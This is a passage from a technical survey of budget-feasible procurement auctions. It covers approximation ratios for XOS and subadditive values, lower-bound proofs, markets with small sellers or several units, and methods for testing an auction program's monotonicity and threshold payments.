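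Much of the factor of 768 comes from loose bounds in the proof and from replaceable parts of the auction. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms on Matroids* (2016) keeps the same auction but tunes the 8 in the rate, and proves a ratio of 436. Using the randomized auction of Gravin and colleagues in step 6 would replace a 3 in the proof with a 2, which alone lowers 768 to 512. Neogi, Pashkovich and Swamy (2024) improved the factor significantly and showed that demand queries, without XOS queries, are enough for a fast auction with a constant ratio.

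Hiring only the top seller always obtains at least opt/n, because n sellers without complements are together worth at most n times the best of them. A guarantee of opt/436 therefore improves on this only when there are more than 436 sellers, though the auction may do much better than its guarantee.

Special structure helps more. In many XOS problems the buyer can use only certain combinations of sellers, and any part of a usable combination is also usable, as in the matching problem with jobs and hours. Each usable combination defines an additive function that counts only that combination's members, and v is the maximum of these functions. In 2016, Amanatidis and colleagues gave a general scheme for building fast auctions, both randomized and deterministic, for a class of such problems.

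A buyer with XOS values who must decide on each seller as they arrive cannot guarantee a constant approximation ratio. *Repeated Descent* proves that the loss must grow with the logarithm of the number of sellers when they arrive in random order.

### From XOS to subadditive values

Step 5 fails for subadditive values such as those of the three identical items, where any one or two are worth 1 and all three are worth 2. An additive function that never overstates the value of a pair gives all three items at most 1.5 in total, or 0.5 per item.

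Bei and colleagues therefore replace v with ṽ, the closest XOS function that never exceeds v. For each set S, they compute ṽ(S) by solving a linear program that assigns a weight to every set of sellers. The program minimizes the sum of the weights times the sets' values, subject to the condition that, for each member of S, the weights of the sets containing her add up to at least 1.

If the weights had to be whole numbers, the program's minimum would be v(S), because subadditivity means that splitting S never lowers the total value. Fractional weights can give a smaller minimum. A weight of 1/2 on each pair covers the three items with a total of 1.5, so ṽ is 1.5 while v is 2. The ratio v(S)/ṽ(S), here 4/3, is the program's integrality gap.

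The new function is XOS because covers can be combined. If weighted sets cover S, and other weighted sets cover each of those sets, then multiplying the weights gives another cover of S, whose total weighted value is at least ṽ(S).

The same program appears in cooperative game theory as a problem about sharing a bill. Three people together owe 2, but any one or two of them could have had the same service for 1. If no pair pays more than 1, the three pay at most 1.5 in total, which doesn't cover the bill. Bondareva and Shapley proved that the most that can be collected without overcharging any group always equals the program's minimum.

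The buyer then runs the XOS auction with ṽ in place of v. Sellers care only about money and v is public, so the replacement gives no seller a new reason to lie, and the payments stay within the budget as before. The set the buyer gets is worth at least as much under v as under ṽ, and the best set's value under ṽ is at least 1/I of its value under v, where I is the largest gap. The approximation ratio is therefore at most 768·I.

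For some problems, such as choosing where to open facilities that serve customers, the gap is bounded by a constant. In general it can be as large as order log n, and computing ṽ may take exponential time.

#### Offering everyone the same price

*Budget Feasible Mechanism Design via Random Sampling* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2011) introduced a faster auction that avoids the linear program. The buyer again samples half the sellers to get an estimate W. Then, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the buyer looks for a valuable set of at most k sellers among the remaining ones who bid at most B/k. The buyer hires the first such set worth at least (log log n)/(80 log n) of W and pays each member B/k. As before, the buyer may hire the top seller instead, depending on a coin flip.

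In round k, the search for a good set uses only which sellers bid at or below B/k. A winner in that round who lowers her bid was already eligible in every round up to k, so the outcome stays the same. If she bids more than B/k, she is ineligible in that round and in all later ones, where the price is lower. Her threshold payment is therefore B/k, and with at most k winners, total spending is at most B.

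The auction always buys something when the sample is fair. The sellers in the best purchase among those remaining can be ordered from most to least expensive and cut into groups, each small enough that an equal split of the budget among its members would cover each member's cost. If every group were worth too little for the auction to buy, there would have to be more than about 5·log n/log log n groups. For the whole purchase to cost at most B, the groups would then have to grow so quickly that the last one had more than n members, which is impossible with only n sellers.

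The resulting ratio is of the order of log n/log log n. Balkanski and colleagues later matched it with a deterministic auction.

### Random prices that work against any costs

For some time, no one knew whether any auction has a constant ratio for subadditive values. Suppose the buyer has found a valuable set S* whose total cost is within the budget B, and wants to make its sellers posted offers that add up to B. Any fixed list of offers can fail. If the offers are 50, 30 and 20, the costs may be 51, 31 and 18, and only the third seller accepts. With any number of offers, costs can be chosen in the same way so that only one seller accepts.

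Bei and colleagues found a way around this for a buyer who knows the distribution of costs. If every list of costs the distribution can produce adds up to at most B, the buyer draws a second list from the same distribution and uses it as the prices.

The sellers who accept are those whose price is at least their cost. Every seller is in this group, in the group whose cost is at least their price, or in both, so by subadditivity the two groups' values add up to at least v(S*). Costs and prices come from the same distribution, so swapping them changes nothing on average, and the two groups have the same expected value. The group that accepts is therefore worth at least v(S*)/2 on average.

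This argument allows sellers' costs to rise and fall together, for example with the price of oil. A typical draw from the distribution may then be far from today's costs, so the buyer should still estimate the market from actual bids, using half of them as a sample. In the full auction, the buyer takes this sample and picks S* as in the XOS auction, then draws the prices from the distribution conditional on the sample's costs and on S* having the best score.

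Bei and colleagues use Yao's minimax principle to drop the assumption that the buyer knows the distribution of costs. If for each distribution there is an auction that does well on average, then a single lottery over auctions does well for every list of costs. This proves that some lottery achieves a constant ratio, but it doesn't show which one.

Neogi, Pashkovich and Swamy (2024) constructed an explicit auction. Their argument amounts to a game over S*, in which the buyer picks a list of prices and an opponent picks a list of costs, and each list adds up to at most B. The buyer's score is the value of the set of sellers whose prices cover their costs. If the opponent picks costs at random, the buyer can draw prices from the same distribution and score at least v(S*)/2 on average. By the minimax theorem, a single distribution over prices then guarantees an average score of at least v(S*)/2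 against every list of costs.

The buyer can compute that choice in advance from v and S*, then draw the prices without looking at the bids in S*. The auction takes exponential time because the computation is a linear program with a variable for every possible price list. Ten sellers, a budget of 100 and whole-unit prices already give about 47 trillion lists. The auction also uses a stronger query than a demand query to find an S* whose costs fit the budget.

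### A fast auction with random groups

In 2025, Neogi and colleagues reduced the ratio for fast auctions to the order of log log n, using only demand queries. Their idea is to spend the whole budget on one randomly chosen group of sellers. Suppose the sellers in S* fall into ten groups, each with a good share of the total value. Whatever the costs are, the chosen group accounts on average for only a tenth of them, so the budget is ten times as large relative to the costs it has to cover.

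Exact groups need not exist, so the buyer looks for a random subset of S* that maximizes expected value while including each seller with probability at most κ. Let M(κ) be the maximum expected value. The buyer can solve the linear program that defines M(κ) using demand queries.

After drawing a subset S, the buyer applies the same program to S. Let m be the best expected value of a random part of S under the same limit κ. The program's dual solution gives a number p_i for each seller and a constant μ such that every subset X of S is worth at most p(X) + μ, and κ·p(S) + μ = m. The buyer scales the p_i so that they add up to B and offers them as prices.

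Suppose the sellers in S cost at most κB in total. Those who refuse have costs above their offers, so their offers total less than κB. Their p_i then total less than κ·p(S), and these sellers are together worth at most m. By subadditivity, the sellers who accept are together worth at least v(S) − m.

The average of v(S) is M(κ). The average of m is at most M(κ²), because a random part of a random subset includes each seller with probability at most κ². The buyer therefore gets at least M(κ) − M(κ²) on average, apart from the rare cases in which S is too expensive.

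The log log n comes from the choice of κ. The candidates are 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, each the square of the one before. M(1/4) is at least v(S*)/4, and M(1/n²) is at most v(S*)/n. Going from 1/4 to 1/n² takes about log log n squarings, so at least one squaring must lower M by v(S*)/(8 log log n) or more, and κ is chosen from that step.

#### Survivors who cost too much

The guarantee for these offers holds only if the items in S* cost at most B/(16 log log n) in total. If they cost more, the buyer computes an additive function q such that q(X) is never more than the value S* would lose without X. In the example of three identical items, q assigns 0.5 to each item.

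The function q captures enough value because of how the filter chose S*. The 2025 auction uses a rate of W/(2B), so removing any subset X from S* would lose at least W/(2B) times the cost of X. This means that multiplying costs by W/(2B) gives one possible q. If the survivors have a high total cost, their total under q must also be large.

The buyer offers each seller i a payment of 4B/W times q_i. It then buys from the sellers who accept, in a fixed order, and stops before the sum of their q_i would exceed W/4, so it pays at most B in total.

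The auction chooses at random, with fixed probabilities, between running these two stages and hiring the top seller, so the survivors' bids don't affect which method it uses.

In either stage, a winner cannot change S* or the offers, so she is paid the smaller of her offer and τ_i, the highest bid that keeps her in S*. The offers sum to at most the budget, so the payments do too.

The log log n bound improves on log n/log log n only in very large markets. With logarithms to base 2, both equal 4 at n = 65,536. The proof guarantees about opt/(2880·log log n), which is better than the guarantee from hiring the top seller alone only when there are more than roughly 11,000 sellers.

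#### What is still missing

No one has found a fast auction with a constant ratio for subadditive values. Neogi and colleagues show that it would be enough to find a κ for which M(κ) − M(κ²) is a constant fraction of v(S*). But Dütting, Kesselheim and Lucier, who introduced this approach for selling items to buyers who arrive one at a time, gave an example in which no such κ exists. They suggested giving each seller her own limit κ_i instead, but no one knows whether suitable limits always exist.

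*A Constant-Factor Single-Sample Prophet Inequality for Subadditive Valuations* (2026) proves a limit for a closely related game, in which an algorithm chooses a random list of scores without access to a rival's list. To secure a constant fraction of the value against every possible rival, the algorithm needs exponentially many value and demand queries. The 2025 auction has a similar restriction, since the buyer draws the random prices without looking at the costs in S*. A fast auction with a constant ratio may therefore have to let each seller's price depend on the other survivors' bids.

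### Sellers with several items

The auctions above also assume that each seller has one item. *Multidimensional Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design* (Neogi, Pashkovich and Swamy, 2025) lets a seller own several items and report a cost for every combination of them. Because a report is then no longer a single number, Myerson's theorem does not apply, and payments are not simply thresholds.

A seller who owns more than one item can force a truthful deterministic auction to spend the whole budget on a low-value item. Suppose B = 100 and the only seller owns an item worth 1, which costs her 1, and an item worth 1,000, which costs her 2. If her costs were instead 100 for the first item and more than 100 for the second, a deterministic auction with a finite approximation ratio would have to buy the first item and pay her 100. She can always report those costs and earn 99, so a truthful auction must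 let her earn at least 99 when she reports her real costs. Since the auction can't pay more than 100, it can buy only the item that costs 1, and the buyer gets a value of 1 instead of 1,001.

Neogi and colleagues prove that no auction of this kind can have a ratio better than n against opt, where n is now the number of items, even if it is randomized and keeps to the budget only on average. They therefore measure auctions against a weaker benchmark, the best affordable value that remains after removing the items of the seller who matters most. Against this benchmark they obtain constant ratios for XOS values and a ratio of order log k for subadditive values, where k is the number of sellers. The benchmark is close to opt when no single seller contributes much to the best purchase.

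## How much value the budget and truthfulness cost

Part of the loss in these ratios comes from loose proofs and the need for fast computation. The rest is unavoidable when the buyer needs both honest bids and a hard budget, though neither requirement causes a loss alone. A buyer who knows the costs can obtain opt within the budget. If the buyer needs honest bids but is free to overspend, choosing the most valuable set whose bids total at most B also obtains opt. That rule is monotone because when a winner lowers her bid, only sets that contain her become cheaper. But its threshold payments can add up to far more than B.

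The proofs below show how much value a buyer must lose when an auction has to be truthful and stay within the budget. They use additive valuations, so the results also apply to every broader class that includes them, and they hold regardless of the buyer's computing power.

### Two sellers and a ratio of 2

Let B = 100, and let two sellers be worth 1 each. If both have a cost of 51, the budget covers only one of them. An auction with a finite ratio has to hire one, say seller 1. Now lower seller 1's cost to 1. She still wins by monotonicity, and she must be paid at least 51 because she would also have won with a bid of 51. At most 49 remains, which is too little for seller 2. The buyer gets a value of 1, although the two sellers' costs total only 52.

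Singer uses this argument, with costs just above half the budget, to show that no deterministic auction has a ratio below 2. The auction pays 51 to a seller whose cost is 1 because her threshold does not fall when her cost does. So even when the first seller's cost is low, the auction cannot spend on seller 2 the money it would need if that cost were high. All the proofs in this section rely on this effect.

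When all items are worth the same, the equal-split rule achieves the bound by always buying at least half as many items as the buyer could afford.

The loss can be much larger if the buyer makes deterministic take-it-or-leave-it offers without collecting bids. Balkanski and colleagues consider one seller worth √n and n − 1 sellers worth 1 each. If the buyer first offers anything to one of the others, that seller may accept and the valuable seller may cost the whole budget, so the buyer gets 1 instead of √n. If the buyer instead offers the valuable seller the whole budget, that seller accepts, but the others, worth n − 1 together, may have cost almost nothing. Either way, the loss is a factor of about √n.

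### Three sellers and a ratio of 2.41

Chen and colleagues raise the deterministic bound to 1 + √2, or about 2.41. In their example, seller 1 is worth √2 and sellers 2 and 3 are worth 1 each. Suppose a deterministic auction had a ratio below 1 + √2. It would have to meet two conditions:

- If the budget covers all three sellers, the auction hires at least two. Hiring seller 1 alone would give √2 out of 2 + √2, which is a ratio of exactly 1 + √2.
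- If the budget covers seller 1 and one of the others, the auction doesn't hire seller 2 alone or seller 3 alone. That would give 1 out of 1 + √2.

If seller 1 were worth x, the two ratios would be (x + 2)/x and x + 1. Setting x = √2 makes them equal.

The key lemma shows that the auction must sometimes reject seller 1 even though the budget would cover both her cost and seller 2's. If B = 100 and seller 3's cost is 70, then any interval between 0 and 30, however narrow, contains a cost c_2 for seller 2 at which seller 1's threshold is below 100 − c_2.

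To see why, suppose this failed for the interval from 20 to 30, so that seller 1's threshold was always at least 100 − c_2. Let seller 1's cost be 0. If seller 2's cost is 24, all three sellers cost 94 together, so the auction must hire two of them. Seller 1 wins and receives at least 76. The remaining 24 can't pay for seller 3, so the auction must hire seller 2 and pay her exactly 24. If seller 2's cost is 26, the same reasoning gives a payment of exactly 26. But the other two bids are the same in both cases, so seller 2's threshold has to be the same too. (For a different interval, seller 1's cost in this argument is 30 minus the interval's upper end.)

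The proof then uses the lemma twice. Suppose the first use gives a cost of 24 for seller 2, at which seller 1's threshold is 71 instead of at least 76. For the second use, exchange the roles of sellers 2 and 3 and apply the lemma to the interval from 24 to 29. Suppose this gives a cost of 26 for seller 3, at which seller 1's threshold is again 71, below 74. Let seller 1's cost be 73, which is above both thresholds.

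| Cost of seller 1 | Cost of seller 2 | Cost of seller 3 | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 24 | 70 | Seller 1 loses, although she and seller 2 cost 97. The auction must hire sellers 2 and 3, so seller 3's threshold is at least 70. |
| 73 | 70 | 26 | Seller 1 loses, although she and seller 3 cost 99. The auction must hire sellers 2 and 3, so seller 2's threshold is at least 70. |
| 73 | 24 | 26 | Sellers 2 and 3 both bid below their thresholds, so both win. The auction owes them at least 140. |

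Seller 3's cost leaves more than 71 of the budget because the second interval ends at 29. Whatever their exact values, seller 1 can have a cost that exceeds both of her thresholds and still fits the budget alongside either partner.

### Lotteries cannot beat 2

Randomness helps in Singer's example. The buyer can offer 51 to one seller and 49 to the other, flipping a coin to decide who gets which. If the costs are 1 and 51, both sellers accept half the time, so the expected value is 1.5 instead of 1. If both costs are 51, exactly one seller accepts, which is the best possible result.

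A proof that covers lotteries therefore needs more markets. Chen and colleagues use markets with two sellers worth 1 each, whose costs add up to the budget of 100: 1 and 99, 2 and 98, and so on up to 99 and 1. A buyer who knew the costs could afford both sellers in every market.

By the same argument that ruled out lotteries for the two-link route, a deterministic auction can hire both sellers in at most one of these 99 markets. (Chen and colleagues take a slightly longer path, adding markets that cost more than the budget with a tiny probability.)

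Averaged over the 99 markets, a deterministic auction therefore gets a value of at most 1 + 1/99. By another use of Yao's principle, the same limit applies to a lottery over deterministic auctions, so in at least one market the lottery's expected value is at most 1 + 1/99, while opt is 2. With more finely spaced costs, the ratio of opt to the lottery's expected value approaches 2.

The randomized auction of Gravin and colleagues achieves a ratio of 2, so this bound is exact for additive values. It also showed that randomness helps. Earlier results had placed the best randomized ratio between 2 and 3 and the best deterministic ratio between 2.41 and 3.41, so the two could have been equal.

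### Why the deterministic ratio of 3 is hard to improve

Gravin and colleagues show that no deterministic auction has a ratio below 3 against the fractional optimum. Suppose B = 100 and three sellers each have value 1 and cost 51. The auction can hire only one. If her cost falls to 0, her threshold is still at least 51, so the buyer can't hire anyone else and gets value 1. The fractional optimum is then 1 + 100/51, or about 2.96, and it approaches 3 as the other costs approach 50.

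In the same market opt is only 2, because the buyer can't use 96 percent of a second expensive seller. The bound of 3 therefore doesn't apply to opt, and the best deterministic ratio for additive values lies between 2.41 and 3. Earlier proofs for additive values all compared the auction with the fractional optimum. Gravin and colleagues conclude that getting below 3 requires quite a different approach, designed for opt.

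### Relaxing truthfulness

These limits depend on full truthfulness. De Keijzer and colleagues require only that an auction not be obviously manipulable. Such an auction does not have to pay a winner her threshold against each particular set of other bids, so it can keep less money in reserve. With this weaker requirement, they obtain a deterministic ratio of 2 even for subadditive values, and show that 2 is the best possible even for additive values. They also give a simple randomized auction that is approximately optimal.

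For submodular values, the platform that collects no bids also does better than the known truthful auctions. Anagnostides and colleagues note that their lottery has a ratio of 3 at its worst equilibrium, compared with 3.798 for the best known truthful auction.

### The best known ratios

The table lists the best truthful auctions as of December 2026. All run in polynomial time except the one in the last row. The auctions for XOS and subadditive values need demand queries.

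| Values | Deterministic | Randomized | What is settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, equal | 2, Singer | 2 | Both are tight. |
| Additive | 3, Gravin and colleagues | 2, Gravin and colleagues | The randomized ratio is tight. The deterministic one is between 2.41 and 3. |
| Submodular | 3.798, Han and Lu | 3.798, the same auction | Open: 2.41 to 3.798, and 2 to 3.798 |
| Submodular, where an extra seller can lower the value | 18.9, Cui and colleagues | 9.742, Han and Lu | Open |
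| XOS | order log n/log log n, Balkanski and colleagues | a constant below 436, Neogi, Pashkovich and Swamy (2024) | Open |
| Subadditive | order log n/log log n, Balkanski and colleagues | order log log n, Neogi and colleagues | Open |
| Subadditive, exponential time | as above | a constant, Neogi, Pashkovich and Swamy (2024) | Open |

The deterministic entry for XOS values comes from the subadditive row because every XOS value is subadditive. Anagnostides and colleagues report the figure of 9.742, which is lower than the 11.7 that Cui and colleagues cite as the best.

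In every open row, the proven limits are still 2.41 and 2, which come from markets with two or three sellers and additive values. The need for fast computation doesn't raise them for submodular values, because the factor a fast algorithm loses even with known costs, up to e/(e − 1) or about 1.58, is less than 2. The large ratios for wider classes may therefore be due more to current methods than to the problem itself. Gravin and colleagues conjecture that the true ratio for subadditive values is still 2 if computing time doesn't matter. Their reason is that a lottery over posted prices already achieves 2 when the buyer knows that the budget covers all the sellers' costs.

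Different papers give different ratios for Singer's original auctions. Chen and colleagues cite 112 for submodular values and 6 for additive ones, while the 2013 version of Singer's paper gives about 117.7 and 5. The figures changed between versions of the paper, and later auctions improve on all four. Some papers state the ratio as a fraction of opt, so Cui and colleagues' 0.0528 is equivalent to a ratio of 18.9.

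### When every seller is small

The limits of 2 and 2.41 rely on a seller whose threshold exceeds half the budget. Anari and colleagues studied markets where each seller's cost is tiny compared with B, as on a crowdsourcing platform. The best ratio for additive values is then e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, so the buyer is guaranteed 63 percent of the best affordable value instead of 50 percent.

The proportional-share rule doesn't reach this figure, because it pays everyone the same price per unit of value. Suppose B = 100 and 2,000 sellers are worth 1 each. Half of them have no cost and half have a cost of 0.1. The buyer could afford all 2,000 if it knew the costs. But hiring even one seller with a cost of 0.1 would mean paying everyone 0.1, and 1,001 payments of 0.1 exceed the budget. The rule therefore hires only the 1,000 sellers with no cost.

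Anari and colleagues let the buyer purchase part of an item, such as some of a worker's hours, and buy a larger part from cheaper sellers. Let z be a seller's cost per unit of value, divided by a scale r that is the same for everyone. The buyer purchases a fraction ln(e − z) of the seller's item, which is all of it at z = 0 and none at z = e − 1. The item can be divided into many thin slices, each with its own threshold, and the seller receives the threshold for each slice she sells. The buyer lowers r until the payments add up to B.

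In the example, r stops at 0.0706. The free sellers sell their whole items and receive 0.0706 each. The others sell 26.4 percent of theirs and receive 0.0294 each. The buyer spends 100 and gets a value of about 1,264, or 63.2 percent of 2,000. It can afford part of each expensive item because only 26.4 percent of each free seller's item now has a threshold of 0.1 or more.

The shape of the curve gives the guarantee. Measure money so that r = 1. Let x be the fraction that the buyer purchases from a seller, and α the fraction in the fractional optimum. Per unit of value, the buyer pays her G = ex − e^x + 1, and her cost is at least g = e − e^x. Then

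G − α·g = e·x − (e − 1)·α − (1 − α)(e^x − 1) ≤ e·x − (e − 1)·α.

We multiply each seller's inequality by that seller's value and add the results. The G terms are the payments, so they sum to B. The α·g terms sum to at most B because the fractional optimum fits the budget. The left side is therefore at least 0, so e times the buyer's value is at least (e − 1) times the fractional optimum.

This auction isn't yet truthful, because a seller's bid affects r. Anari and colleagues therefore compute a separate r for each seller, as if she had bid 0. A bid of 0 raises the payments at any given r, so each seller's r is no higher than the common r. No seller receives more than she would have at the common r, so the total stays within B.

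This correction reduces the buyer's value only slightly when each seller's cost is small relative to the budget. If the items are worth the same, the buyer is guaranteed about 59 percent of the best value when no cost exceeds B/20, and about 61 percent when none exceeds B/40. For indivisible items, Anari and colleagues turn the auction into a lottery with the same limiting ratio.

#### Why 63 percent is the limit

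Even with very many sellers, the buyer has to overpay the cheap ones because their costs are private. Anari and colleagues prove that no truthful auction can guarantee more than about 63 percent of the value the buyer could get if it knew every seller's cost, even if the auction is randomized and respects the budget only on average.

They use sellers worth 1 each whose costs are independent random draws. A seller's cost is at most t with probability F(t) = 1/(e(1 − t)), for t from 0 up to 1 − 1/e. About 37 percent of sellers therefore have no cost. Multiplying out gives F(t) = 1/e + t·F(t). If a seller faces an offer of t, the left side is her chance of selling and t·F(t) is her expected payment. Above free sellers' 1/e, each unit of money therefore buys one item on average, whatever prices the buyer chooses. (An offer above 1 − 1/e does worse, because everyone has already accepted.)

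In a truthful auction, a seller's threshold doesn't depend on her own cost, so it acts like a take-it-or-leave-it offer. With N sellers, the auction buys on average at most N/e items plus its expected payments. If the budget equals the sellers' expected total cost, (1 − 2/e)·N, the auction buys at most (1 − 1/e)·N items on average, while a buyer who knew the costs could buy nearly all N. With 1,000 sellers and a budget of 264, offering every seller a price of 0.418 reaches this limit, since about 632 accept.

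For submodular values, Anari and colleagues assume instead that each seller's value is tiny compared with opt. They obtain a ratio of 2 in exponential time and 3 in polynomial time. Jalaly and Tardos later lowered the polynomial-time ratio to about 2.58.

#### One seller with many units

A market of many small items doesn't guarantee a good approximation ratio if one seller owns a lot of them. *Truthful Multi-unit Procurements with Budgets* shows that when sellers can supply several identical units, no universally truthful auction has a ratio better than ln n, where n is the total number of units.

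An example with one seller shows why. Let B = 100, and suppose she has n units worth 1 each, with the same private cost per unit. The buyer could afford one unit at a cost of 100, two at 50, three at 33.3, and so on. An auction with a ratio of α must buy at least 1/α units on average at the first cost, 2/α at the second and 3/α at the third. The first 1/α of a unit therefore has a threshold of at least 100, the next 1/α at least 50, the next at least 33.3, and so on. If her true cost is 100/n, she sells all these portions and receives at least (100/α)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). This can't exceed 100, so α is at least 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is more than ln n. For 1,000 units, the sum is about 7.5.

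The paper also gives an auction with a ratio of 4(1 + ln n) for buyers who value each additional unit from a seller less than the one before. The lower bound grows without limit as the units become smaller and more numerous, so Anari and colleagues can allow divisible items only when every seller's total cost is small compared with the budget.

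## Checking an auction and its assumptions before use

Every guarantee so far assumes that the program running the auction pays exact thresholds and that the market fits the model: one indivisible item per seller, values and a budget that nobody can influence, and sellers who act alone. A buyer can test the program by rerunning it, but this doesn't check the assumptions about the market, and the guarantees can fail if any of those is false.

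### Rerunning the auction with one bid changed

The tester only has to submit bids and look at the winners and payments. As when checking a filter, first fix the order for breaking ties and the random draws. Then, for a given list of bids:

1. For each winner, search for the highest bid at which she still wins, with the other bids held fixed.
2. Compare that figure with what the program pays her.
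3. For every seller, try a range of bids from zero to B. She may go from winning to losing as her bid rises, but never from losing to winning.
4. Check that a winner's payment is the same at all her winning bids.
5. Add up the thresholds from step 1 and check that they total at most B.
6. Repeat all of this for every outcome of the coin flips.

The search in step 1 uses bisection. In the four-seller example with B = 100, seller 1 wins with a bid of 18 and loses with a bid of 100. She loses at the midpoint, 59, then wins at 38.5 and loses at 48.75. Each rerun halves the gap, so fourteen reruns find her threshold, 44, to the cent. A program that left out the second term of the payment formula would pay her 44.44. It would fail only step 2, because 44.44 doesn't depend on her bid and the true thresholds total 99, which leaves room in the budget for the extra 0.44.

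Step 5 adds up the thresholds instead of the program's payments because wrong payments can make a rule that overspends appear to stay within budget. For example, a buyer might hire either the proportional-share winners or the top seller, whichever is worth more. In the earlier market, the thresholds under this rule totaled 133.33, but the usual formula would have paid exactly the budget of 100.

Bisection gives a meaningful answer only if the rule is monotone. When contributions overlap, the same comparison let advertisement a win with a bid of 4.5 but lose with a bid of 1. A search that starts at 4.5 finds a limit of 4.8 without revealing the problem. Step 3 exposes it if the tester also tries low bids. The most useful bids to try are zero, B, and those just above and below each point where the seller's place on the list changes.

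Testing every list of bids is impossible, since twenty sellers with a hundred possible bids each give 10^40 lists. Milionis and Pires (2026), in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, prove that finding a single hidden violation can take exponentially many runs. They therefore look for rules that are far from monotone, meaning that at least a share ε of the outcomes would have to change to make them monotone. Their test picks a seller and the other sellers' bids at random, then compares the outcomes of two of that seller's bids. With n sellers and m possible bids, the number of runs grows like n·log(m)/ε, and no test can do much better. For the twenty sellers at ε = 1 percent, this is about 13,000 times a constant.

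This test never rejects a monotone rule, so any violation it finds is real. A pass means only that violations are rare among all possible lists, and they may still be common among the bids the buyer will receive. The tester should add lists that resemble the expected bids, as well as edge cases with ties, zero costs, or a single very valuable seller.

A monotonicity check must change only one bid at a time. Milionis and Pires describe a rule for two bidders that, adapted to sellers, hires both if both bid high, neither if both bid low, and only the low bidder otherwise. If both sellers switch from high bids to low ones, both lose, yet the rule is monotone because neither seller ever loses by lowering her own bid alone.

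When auctions run constantly, as they do for online ads, a tester can experiment with bids in live auctions. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (2019) gives an algorithm that chooses which alternative bids to try, to quickly estimate how much a bidder could gain by lying.

| Test result | Likely design error |
|---|---|
| The program pays more than the threshold | A missing cap, such as the refused seller's price, the filter threshold or the limit from the top-seller comparison |
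| The program pays less than the threshold | The seller has another way to win that the formula ignores: a different position on the list, a second round, or hiring as the top seller |
| The payment moves with the winner's own bid | The formula uses something her bid affects, such as her marginal contribution in the order of this particular run |
| A seller loses by bidding less | Her bid affects a comparison, an average or an approximate optimum that decides who wins |
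| The thresholds total more than B | The selection rule is too generous: it may divide the whole budget although contributions overlap, or run two auctions with a full budget each |
| Payments exceed B by a few cents | Rounding |

### Ties and rounding

Computers store most fractions inexactly, so the order of two sellers with the same value per cost may change between runs. The program can avoid this by working in whole cents and multiplying instead of dividing. The test c_k ≤ B·v_k/V, where V is the total value of the sellers up to and including k, becomes c_k·V ≤ B·v_k, which involves only whole numbers if the values are whole.

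The buyer should round payments down to the cent. If six equal sellers split a budget of 100, ordinary rounding gives each 16.67, and the buyer owes 100.02. Rounding down to 16.66 keeps the total at 99.96. If bids are also in whole cents, no winner receives less than she bid, because a whole-cent bid below 16.666… is at most 16.66. If the program accepted a bid of 16.665, the winner would receive half a cent less than she bid.

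When bids are in whole cents, the auction is also truthful if it pays a seller one cent more than that seller's highest winning bid, because a seller whose cost equals that payment gains nothing by selling. Step 2 should therefore allow a one-cent difference, but step 5 should not.

### Sellers with several units

If a seller offers several units at the same private cost each, every unit has its own threshold, and she is paid the sum of the thresholds for the units she sells. *Truthful Multi-unit Procurements with Budgets* applies the proportional-share rule to a list of units instead of sellers, and the payments can then exceed the budget even when values simply add up. For example, suppose the budget is B = 100, seller 1 has two units worth 30 and 20 at a cost of 20 each, and seller 2 has one unit worth 30 at a cost of 24. The buyer takes all three units.

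| Unit | Value | Share of B in the final set | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1, first unit | 30 | 37.50 | 50.00 |
| Seller 2 | 30 | 37.50 | 37.50 |
| Seller 1, second unit | 20 | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| Total | 80 | 100.00 | 112.50 |

Seller 1 has one bid for both units. If she raises it towards 50, her second unit drops out, and her first unit's share is then calculated from a total value of 60 instead of 80. The budget proof for single items no longer holds, because a winner can change the rest of the purchase through her own other units.

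The paper shows that the s-th most valuable unit bought has a threshold of at most B/s, so with n units the payments total at most (1 + ln n)·B. To keep expected payments within B, the auction uses this rule with probability only 1/(2(1 + ln n)). With probability 1/2, it pays B for one unit from the seller whose first unit is most valuable. In the remaining cases, it buys nothing.

The budget therefore holds only on average. Suppose a single seller has 1,000 units worth 1 each, at a cost of 0.1 per unit. The average payment is about 97, which is within the budget, but about 6 percent of the time the buyer gets all 1,000 units and owes 749. Step 6 checks for this problem. The paper notes that the buyer could instead pay the average in every outcome, but then truthfulness would also hold only on average. In the example, the seller would sometimes supply units that cost her 100 and receive 97.

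When sellers' contributions overlap, step 3 has to count the units bought from each seller. In the paper's three-seller example, the greedy rule buys two units from a seller who bids slightly more than 1 but only one if she bids slightly less. The lower bid moves her first unit ahead of another seller's, and the rule then ranks a third seller's units above her second.

A hard budget is possible if the buyer can afford everything that any one seller offers. Under that assumption, *Partial Allocations in Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design* (Amanatidis, Klumper and colleagues, 2023) gives a deterministic auction with a ratio of 2 + √3, about 3.73. The result applies when values add up across sellers and each further unit from the same seller adds no more value than the one before. The auction starts from the fractional optimum and removes units one by one until a stopping condition holds. The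 assumption rules out the single-seller example unless each of the 1,000 units costs at most 0.1.

### Buying part of an item

Some services, such as a worker's time, can be bought in part. The auction then buys a fraction x(b) that never increases as the seller's bid b rises, and pays her b·x(b) plus the area under the curve x for bids above b. This payment is the sum of the threshold payments for many thin slices of the service.

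Step 4 no longer applies because the payment now changes with the winner's bid, as the fraction does. The tester should instead record the fraction at many bids, compute the area and compare the result with the program's payment.

When sellers are divisible, no truthful auction can guarantee a fixed ratio α if costs may exceed the budget B. If the only seller has a cost c above B, a buyer who knew c could afford the fraction B/c, so the auction would have to buy at least B/(αc) at every such cost. The threshold payment includes the area under this curve, which is infinite, so no budget could cover it. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms for Procurement Auctions with Divisible Agents* (Klumper and Schäfer, 2022) therefore assumes that every cost is at most B. A buyer can discard bids above B, but the guarantee then covers only the remaining sellers.

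Let F be the fractional optimum and F_i the fractional optimum without seller i. Their auction fixes two constants, α and β, in advance. If some sellers are worth at least β·F_i, it hires only the one with the highest ratio of v_i to F_i. Otherwise it does the following:

1. Buy in order of value per cost until the total value is α·F, taking the last seller in part.
2. Drop every seller whose cost exceeds her cap, v_i·B/(α(1 + β)·F_i).

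Her own bid does not affect her cap. The fraction she sells never rises with her bid and is zero when she bids above the cap, so she receives at most that fraction times her cap. In this case F is less than (1 + β)·F_i, so her payment is at most B/(α·F) times the value she sells. The total value sold is at most α·F, so the payments total at most B.

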